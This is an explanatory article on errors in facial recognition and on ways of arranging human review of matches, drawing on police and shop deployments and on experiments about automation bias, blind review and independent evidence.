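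Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance is a good explanation depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about once in 2,400 samples if a quarter were. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on it.

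The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. Other accounts, including Big Brother Watch's, put the number of faces at 4.2 million. None of the 12 led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Thompson's stop did not lead to an arrest either, so a count of wrongful arrests would leave it out, along with other cases in which police stopped, questioned and released someone.

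UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that by November 2026 the Met was crediting the technology with more than 3,000 arrests since 2024. The Met had not yet published a 2026 annual report.

### Wrong alerts as a share of what?

Police usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a much smaller percentage than dividing by the number of alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives interim police figures from a trial in Western Australia, where the system scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The published error rate, based on faces scanned, was 0.0009 per cent. Dividing by alerts gives 3.8 per cent.

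The police have since published final figures for the trial, which ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. British Transport Police ran a trial with the same NEC software at London railway stations, and Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports the results.

| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
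|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, interim | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial was the most accurate by the first measure but failed completely by the second, because its only alert was false.

For someone who is not on the watchlist, the risk of walking past a camera is the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which depends heavily on how many of the people scanned are on the list.

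In Western Australia, there were about 6.5 false alerts and 205 correct ones per million faces, so 3.1 per cent of alerts were wrong. If only ten wanted people per million had walked past, 39 per cent of alerts would have been wrong with the same software and threshold. An officer who has learned to trust alerts at one location could therefore be badly wrong to trust them at another.

Neither percentage shows how well the human check worked. Measuring that requires knowing how many of the nine wrong alerts officers rejected on the screen and how many led them to stop someone, and Western Australia's published summary does not give those figures. For the trial as a whole, it reports 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified and ten people located for welfare reasons. Eurasia Review argues that police should report interventions and later errors alongside both percentages.

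### Shop staff as reviewers

Shops use similar systems to spot people they suspect of theft or violence, and the reviewer may be whichever employee is working that day. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described one such system in its 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software found a match, it alerted staff by email or through a phone app. According to the FTC, the company did not train employees adequately or make clear that alerts could be wrong. A later version let staff report a "bad match", and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

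The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acting on these matches followed customers around, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. One employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The software sometimes matched customers to the same watchlist entry in dozens of shops across the country. Anyone looking at all those alerts together would have seen that most had to be wrong, but an employee dealing with one customer would probably not have known about the others.

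Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that it had run in a limited number of shops and ended years earlier. It settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security.

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner examined a more careful face recognition system in a 2025 inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group that had tried it in 25 shops. Two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone acted on it. The company first set the alert threshold at 90 per cent likeness, then raised it to 92.5 per cent during the trial to reduce misidentifications.

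The cameras made about 226 million scans, often of the same customers many times, and generated 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them. The other 534 were 31 per cent of alerts and 0.0002 per cent of scans. Some may have been correct matches that staff could not confirm in time, but the high share of unconfirmed alerts suggests that employees were willing to reject matches.

Staff who check alerts on the spot can still make mistakes. New Zealand news media reported that staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for someone the shop had banned, and told her to leave although she offered to show identification. The supermarket group Foodstuffs blamed human error. The human check was supposed to catch the software's error, so human error here means that the safeguard failed.

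The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, but he wanted improvements before any permanent or wider use. Foodstuffs appears to have done much better than Rite Aid. But Foodstuffs also had newer software, a stricter threshold and trained staff, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from its two-person check.

### When an officer treats the match as the answer

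Officers can also start a search themselves by photographing someone in front of them. The Met began a six-month pilot of this with 100 trained officers in November 2026. Their phones compare the picture with the Met's custody photographs. UKNIP reports that officers must first exhaust other reasonable ways of identifying the person, and must then weigh any match against what else they know.

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) appears to have put the match ahead of other evidence. Its agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government databases for their identity and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match to the committee's members as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said the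 officials had also told members that an agent may ignore evidence of U.S. citizenship, including a birth certificate.

This is a lawmaker's account of a briefing, not the text of a policy. The public official documents mostly cover other matters. According to an internal privacy review obtained by 404 Media, people cannot refuse to be photographed and the government may keep the pictures for 15 years. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, named NEC as the app's supplier in a list of its AI systems released in January 2026. The department has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that uses a high matching threshold.

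A high threshold makes false matches rarer, but an agent who is allowed to disregard a birth certificate has no way to discover those that still occur. Under the same rule, Shaun Thompson's passport would not have helped him at London Bridge.

404 Media has also reported an error that came to light in court. During an immigration raid in Oregon, an agent scanned a detained woman twice with Mobile Fortify, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The agent could see that something was wrong only because the two scans returned different names. This single case cannot establish an error rate for the app, which agents had used more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago.

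## Which ways of arranging the check do better?

Most reviewers, unlike the immigration agent in Oregon, get only one answer from the system, so they need another way to notice a mistake. Researchers and police forces have suggested changing when the reviewer sees the system's answer, how many people compare the faces, who those people are and what other evidence they need, though some of these ideas have stronger evidence than others.

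| Arrangement | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer answers before seeing the system's answer | Tested on pairs of faces | Extra time on every case |
| The system hides scores and shuffles the candidates | Hiding tested on faces, shuffling on fingerprints | The reviewer loses useful information |
| The list includes faces of people known to be innocent | Proposed for face searches | Longer lists |
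| A computer averages separate ratings | Tested on pairs of faces | Skilled examiners' time |
| A second reviewer works blind | Proposed, with indirect evidence from faces | A second reviewer's time |
| The agency picks reviewers by tested ability | Skill differences tested on faces | Fewer people can do the job |
| Reviewers check only uncertain cases | Proposed | Nobody checks the system's confident errors |
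| Police need evidence that does not depend on the face | Written into some police rules, with no controlled test | Police cannot act on some correct leads |

### Answering before seeing the system's answer

A reviewer who reads "match" before studying two faces may start looking for similarities. Answering before seeing the system's result gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with it, and leaves a record of that opinion.

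In several of the experiments described earlier, people already answered before seeing the system's answer, and they still made errors by following the system. Hua and colleagues had everyone answer first, so their experiment can't show whether the usual order would have been worse. The first answers are still worth keeping, because people were right on 73.9 per cent of those they called "definite" and 57.1 per cent of those they called a guess. A supervisor could use these ratings to find the least reliable decisions. Ratings given after people have seen the system's answer are harder to interpret. The share of "definite" decisions rose from 34 to 44 per cent at that stage, partly because the system had agreed with them.

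*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without the system, 40 with the system's answer beside the faces, and 40 by answering first. In the last case, they saw the system's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and they could then change their minds. The system was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. The table shows the published percentages as numbers per 1,000 decisions.

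| Per 1,000 decisions | System's answer beside the faces | System's answer only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 75 | 75 |
| System errors that became the final decision | 21 | 28 |
| Right answers that people rejected | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong final decisions | 77 | 68 |

People who answered first were right 93.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the system alone. Few groups in these experiments have beaten the system. The improvement over the usual order was not statistically significant, however, and it came entirely from rejecting fewer of the system's right answers. People who answered first also stopped significantly fewer of the system's errors, which is a poor result for a safeguard against false matches.

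Kokje and colleagues attribute this to pairs on which the person and the system made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. This happened on about a quarter of the system's errors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people got about as many of these pairs wrong when the system's answer was beside the faces. On another 12 per cent of the system's errors, the warning led people to change a right answer to a wrong one. These shares are rough, because each person saw only three system errors in each condition.

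In another of their experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the system's answer. They did so on 26.5 per cent of the pairs and were about as accurate overall as when the answer was always visible. When they asked for the answer, they tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where they were least able to spot the system's mistakes.

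Stronger evidence for making people think first comes from a task that did not involve faces. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

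When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, the figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People with no AI system found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over all the meals, including those where the system was right, forcing made no significant difference. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so there is no reason from this study to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

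Users found the forcing designs more complex. The more people liked or trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong, so an agency that let its staff choose the interface might well end up with a less safe one. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain more from the forcing designs, at least when Buçinca and colleagues counted only fully correct replacements.

These results may not carry over well to faces. People who stop to think about a meal can remember that rice has more carbohydrates than chicken, but they may be unable to tell two strangers apart even after stopping to think.

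### Hiding what might sway the reviewer

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of the same idea, called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains how it works with fingerprints. Examiners first write down the features of the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print. They then compare the two and must document any change to their first description. Seeing the suspect's print first could lead an examiner to mistake a smudge for one of its features.

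The FBI made this kind of mistake when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the case. A later version of the method also covers other information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners using it start with the information that is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant.

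Stewart and Kukucka, whose participants had been swayed by an invented criminal record, propose using the method for face searches. In the case of the stolen bank card, it could work like this:

1. The reviewer notes what the frame from the shop shows, including anything too blurred to judge, and then compares it with the candidates. The screen shows the faces in random order, without scores or criminal records.
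2. The reviewer records a decision and the reasons for it.
3. The system reveals the scores and the original ranking.
4. The reviewer may change the decision but must document the change, and the first version stays on file.

Stewart and Kukucka accept that revealing the scores could still bias the final decision. But if a reviewer rejected a man and then accepted him after seeing a score of 98, the record would show both decisions, whereas an ordinary search report would show only the acceptance. A defence lawyer could then ask about the change.

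They did not test the procedure. The main evidence for shuffling is that fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print came first, even when its position was random. But shuffling also discards the useful information in the algorithm's ranking. If the thief is among 50 shuffled candidates, the reviewer will look at about 25 faces on average before reaching him, while a good algorithm would usually have put him at the top.

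One study, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), has directly tested hiding the scores on long lists. The researchers modelled their experiment on the system Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates. They had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it in ten lists of 50 faces. Half of the lists did not contain it. Some people saw a similarity percentage with each face, some saw the percentages but were told to ignore them, and the rest saw none.

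Removing the percentages made no significant difference to accuracy, but the test had only 20 people for each combination of layout and instructions, too few to rule out a useful effect. When people viewed the candidates one at a time and the right face was absent, they picked a stranger from 24 per cent of lists without percentages and 44 per cent of lists with them. The figure was 52 per cent among people told to ignore the percentages. If that pattern is real, removing the percentages works better than telling reviewers to ignore them.

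The layout had a clearer effect. When the right face was not on the list, people picked a stranger 28 per cent of the time from a grid and about 40 per cent of the time when they saw the faces one by one or in a column of four. This goes against another of Stewart and Kukucka's suggestions, which was to show reviewers the candidates one at a time, as in some police lineups, so that they judge each face separately instead of choosing the closest.

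Earlier research does not settle the matter. Naser and colleagues describe two studies by one research team that compared an array of ten faces with a single pair. People wrongly accepted a stranger 23 per cent of the time with the array and 22 per cent with the pair in the first study, and 37 and 15 per cent in the second. A single pair contains only one stranger to pick, so it should produce fewer errors anyway. Naser and colleagues' participants also relied partly on memory, although they could call up the original face beside any candidate. Police reviewers normally have the probe image in front of them throughout.

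### Adding people who cannot be guilty

Stewart and Kukucka would also add known-innocent faces to the list, like the fillers in a lineup. These could be photographs of people who resemble the suspect but died before the crime. If the reviewer picked one, the mistake would be clear before anyone came under suspicion.

Fillers could also tell a police force how often its reviewers pick the wrong person, which most forces have no way of measuring. If the fillers look as much like the probe image as the other strangers do, reviewers should pick a filler about as often as any other innocent candidate:

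$$\text{wrong picks among real candidates}\approx\text{filler picks}\times\frac{\text{innocent candidates per list}}{\text{fillers per list}}$$

If each list has ten innocent candidates and five fillers, and reviewers pick fillers 30 times in a year, they have probably picked about 60 innocent candidates too. The force would not know which 60, but it would know it had a problem and could see which reviewers picked fillers most often.

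The estimate depends on finding fillers that look as much like the suspect as the real candidates do. The software chooses the real candidates from perhaps millions of photographs, so fillers from a small collection would look less like the suspect, and the estimate would be too low. Fillers also make the list longer, which tends to make people less accurate. Using fillers in face searches is still only a proposal.

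### Letting a computer combine the judgements

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the system, which they do badly. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) compared people's results with several mathematical models of how someone might combine their own judgement with a machine's, and found that their performance came closest to the least efficient models. A computer can instead combine the person's judgement with the system's, provided the person rates the faces without seeing the system's score.

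In 2018, a team led by P. Jonathon Phillips at NIST tested people and algorithms on 20 extremely difficult pairs of faces. According to Security Intelligence's *Study reveals benefits of human machine collaboration in face identification*, the participants included professional face examiners, 13 super-recognisers, and 84 people without training in facial examination (53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students). Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 judged the same pairs. The face examiners were more accurate than the untrained group, and the algorithms did better when the researchers combined the algorithms' scores with a face examiner's ratings. Kokje and colleagues report that combining one examiner with one algorithm produced perfect accuracy.

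Averaging an examiner's rating with the algorithm's score can remove errors. In a hypothetical example, an examiner rates each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and a computer converts the algorithm's score to the same scale. The pair counts as a match if the average of the two is above zero.

| What the faces show | Examiner | Algorithm | Average | Result |
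|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, ten years apart | −1 | +3 | +1 | Correct |
| Different people with similar features | −3 | +1 | −1 | Correct |
| Different people who look almost identical | +1 | +2 | +1.5 | False match |

The examiner is wrong about the first pair and the algorithm is wrong about the second, but each time the other is right and more confident, so the average is right. Averaging can't help with the third pair, because both are wrong.

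How much averaging helps therefore depends on how similar their mistakes are. If the errors in both ratings have the same typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, the typical error of the average is:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Averaging cuts the typical error by 29 per cent when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 5 per cent when their correlation is 0.8. People and algorithms tend to find the same pairs hard, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so the real benefit will usually be smaller than 29 per cent.

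The person and the algorithm also need to be roughly equal in skill. If the person's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's but typically twice as large, a simple average will be about 12 per cent less accurate than the algorithm alone. Giving more weight to the more accurate of the two can avoid this, but it requires test results that show which one that is. An untrained shop guard would probably add little to a modern algorithm, but a professional examiner might add a lot.

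The perfect result also calls for some caution. Someone who is wrong on 14 per cent of such pairs would still get 20 out of 20 right about one time in 20. The test also used single pairs, whereas in a police search the software has already chosen every candidate for a high score, so the score is less help to the reviewer in choosing between them.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

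Many police rules call for a second reviewer, but how much this helps depends on what that reviewer knows. Under the Indiana policy described earlier, for example, an analyst sends a colleague the original image and the findings, so the colleague knows from the start whom the analyst picked. This may well sway the colleague, since people in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* followed another person's answer about as readily as a computer's.

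Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, would accept 30 of 100 false matches. If neither sees the other's answer and their errors are unrelated, only nine will get past both. If the second reviewer knows the first answer and goes along with 60 per cent of the first reviewer's mistakes, 18 will get through, and if the second reviewer always agrees, all 30 will.

Even when two reviewers work blind, their errors are partly related because they look at the same faces. Suppose half of the false matches are easy to spot and fool each reviewer 10 per cent of the time, while the rest are close lookalikes and fool each reviewer 50 per cent of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 30 of the 100, but both accept the same 13, almost all of them lookalikes. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* mentions a study by Dowsett and colleagues in which people worked in pairs to match faces. Working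 together helped, but the pairs did no better than the stronger partner, or fell short of what two people with unrelated errors should achieve.

Requiring two people to agree also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of correct matches and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 64 per cent. A third examiner could settle the disagreements, but that would take even more staff time.

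If colleagues receive a case only when the first reviewer has found a match, their review isn't truly blind, because they can guess the first reviewer's answer. To prevent this, the agency would need to mix in cases that the first reviewer had rejected and send the full candidate list instead of a single face. Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification by a qualified colleague for all face searches, but they did not compare it with an ordinary second review. The EU's two-person rule is a step towards blind review because it requires both people to verify the match separately, but it doesn't specify what the second person may know.

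### Choosing better reviewers

An agency could also choose its reviewers more carefully. The differences in individual skill that Carragher and colleagues describe are larger than any improvement a change to the screen has produced.

One test is not enough to find the most skilled people. Someone who is normally right 80 per cent of the time will, by luck, score at least 90 per cent on a test of 40 pairs about once in 13 attempts. The test may also measure the wrong skill. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, scores on the CFMT+, a well-known test of memory for faces, did not predict accuracy in the experiment. The paper warns against identifying super-recognisers from a single test or letting them select themselves. It suggests adding tests such as the beSure-Berlin, whose five parts are made from real-world material and include searching for a face in a crowd.

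A selection test for police reviewers should resemble their work. It would need to include candidate lists without the right person and some wrong answers from the system, since a reviewer can get a high overall score by copying an accurate system. Even then, skill at matching faces may not protect reviewers from bias. The same paper found that irrelevant information about a case influenced decisions about faces, and it could not establish whether expertise reduces the effect, so an agency would still have reason to hide a candidate's criminal record from its best reviewer.

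Groups of ordinary people may be able to rule out some false matches before an expert reviews them. Kurt Luther's research group at Virginia Tech built Second Opinion, a tool for historians trying to identify people in old photographs. Face recognition suggests candidates, and online workers compare them with the unknown person before an expert decides. In a 2019 test with 10 experts and 300 workers, the workers eliminated 75 per cent of the false matches among the software's most confident suggestions. The remaining false matches reached the expert, who could check them against other historical evidence. Police could not easily copy this, since it would mean showing photographs of possible suspects to hundreds of strangers.

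### Checking only the uncertain cases

Skilled reviewers are scarce, so an agency might want to give them only the cases where they are most likely to help. These are usually those with scores near the threshold, where an accurate system makes many of its errors.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 passport checks, and 40 of them are among the 150 cases closest to the threshold. An officer who reviews every case, corrects half of the errors and overturns a tenth of the right answers will correct 25 errors and introduce 95, raising the total to 120. If the same officer reviews only the 150 closest cases, the officer corrects 20 errors and introduces 11, lowering the total to 41. Officers would probably overturn a larger share of the right answers in these harder cases, but the review still reduces errors as long as they overturn fewer than 20 of the 110 right answers.

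The numbers are invented, and the proposal needs a test with real reviewers. Its weakness is that nobody would check the ten errors far from the threshold. At a passport gate, an agency might accept these errors. In a police search, they include the lookalike with a very high score, who is the person police are most likely to arrest. A police force could still give the uncertain cases to its best examiners, but it would have to check the confident ones too.

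Reviewers' doubts could help identify uncertain cases. In cases where Kokje and colleagues' participants disagreed with the system, they were more confident when they correctly rejected its answer than when their final answer was wrong. A case could therefore go to a specialist if the reviewer reported low confidence, even if the system's score was high. This would miss any mistake that the reviewer and the system both made with high confidence.

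### Evidence that does not depend on the face

All the arrangements so far rely on somebody seeing a difference between two faces. There may be no difference to see if the thief in the shop has an identical twin, or if a stranger looks just like him in a blurred frame. More reviewers, or better ones, would then make the same mistake and only increase everyone's confidence in it.

Police can still find the error by looking at something other than the face. New evidence is useful if it would probably look different had the face match been wrong. The location of the suspect's phone meets this test. A second examiner's agreement and a witness's choice from a lineup do not, because both also depend on the face. An arrest record is weak evidence if the search used a database of arrest photographs, since everyone in the database has one.

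Requiring independent evidence can remove far more wrong leads than having another examiner compare the faces. Suppose reviewers have approved 100 leads, of which 60 are right and 40 point to lookalikes whom no examiner can distinguish from the culprit. If another examiner accepts 90 per cent of each kind, 54 right leads and 36 wrong ones remain, so the share of right leads is still 60 per cent. If police instead require independent evidence that the person was involved, and find it for 70 per cent of the right leads and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 42 right leads and two wrong ones remain. About 95 per cent of the remaining leads are then right.

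The drawback is that police can't act on the other 18 correct leads unless more evidence turns up. Some crimes leave little evidence except a picture, and in these cases a face search is most attractive and an error is hardest to discover. Looking for more evidence also takes time, and it can intrude on an innocent person's life if it means searching their phone records. An alibi is often easier to check. In several of the wrongful arrests described earlier, a work record or the suspect's height would have been enough to raise serious doubts.

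The requirement works only if investigators look for evidence against the match as well as for it. A detective who searches through enough records will eventually find something that fits, such as an old address near the shop. *Biased and Biasing* recommends that detectives, like forensic examiners, start with the most objective evidence in a case. In the shop theft, the detective could work out the thief's height from the footage and note any tattoos before learning whose name the search returned, then check the suspect against that description.

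Nobody has run a controlled trial of this rule on face recognition leads. Detroit's settlement comes closest to putting it into practice, because it requires independent evidence before a lineup and before an arrest.
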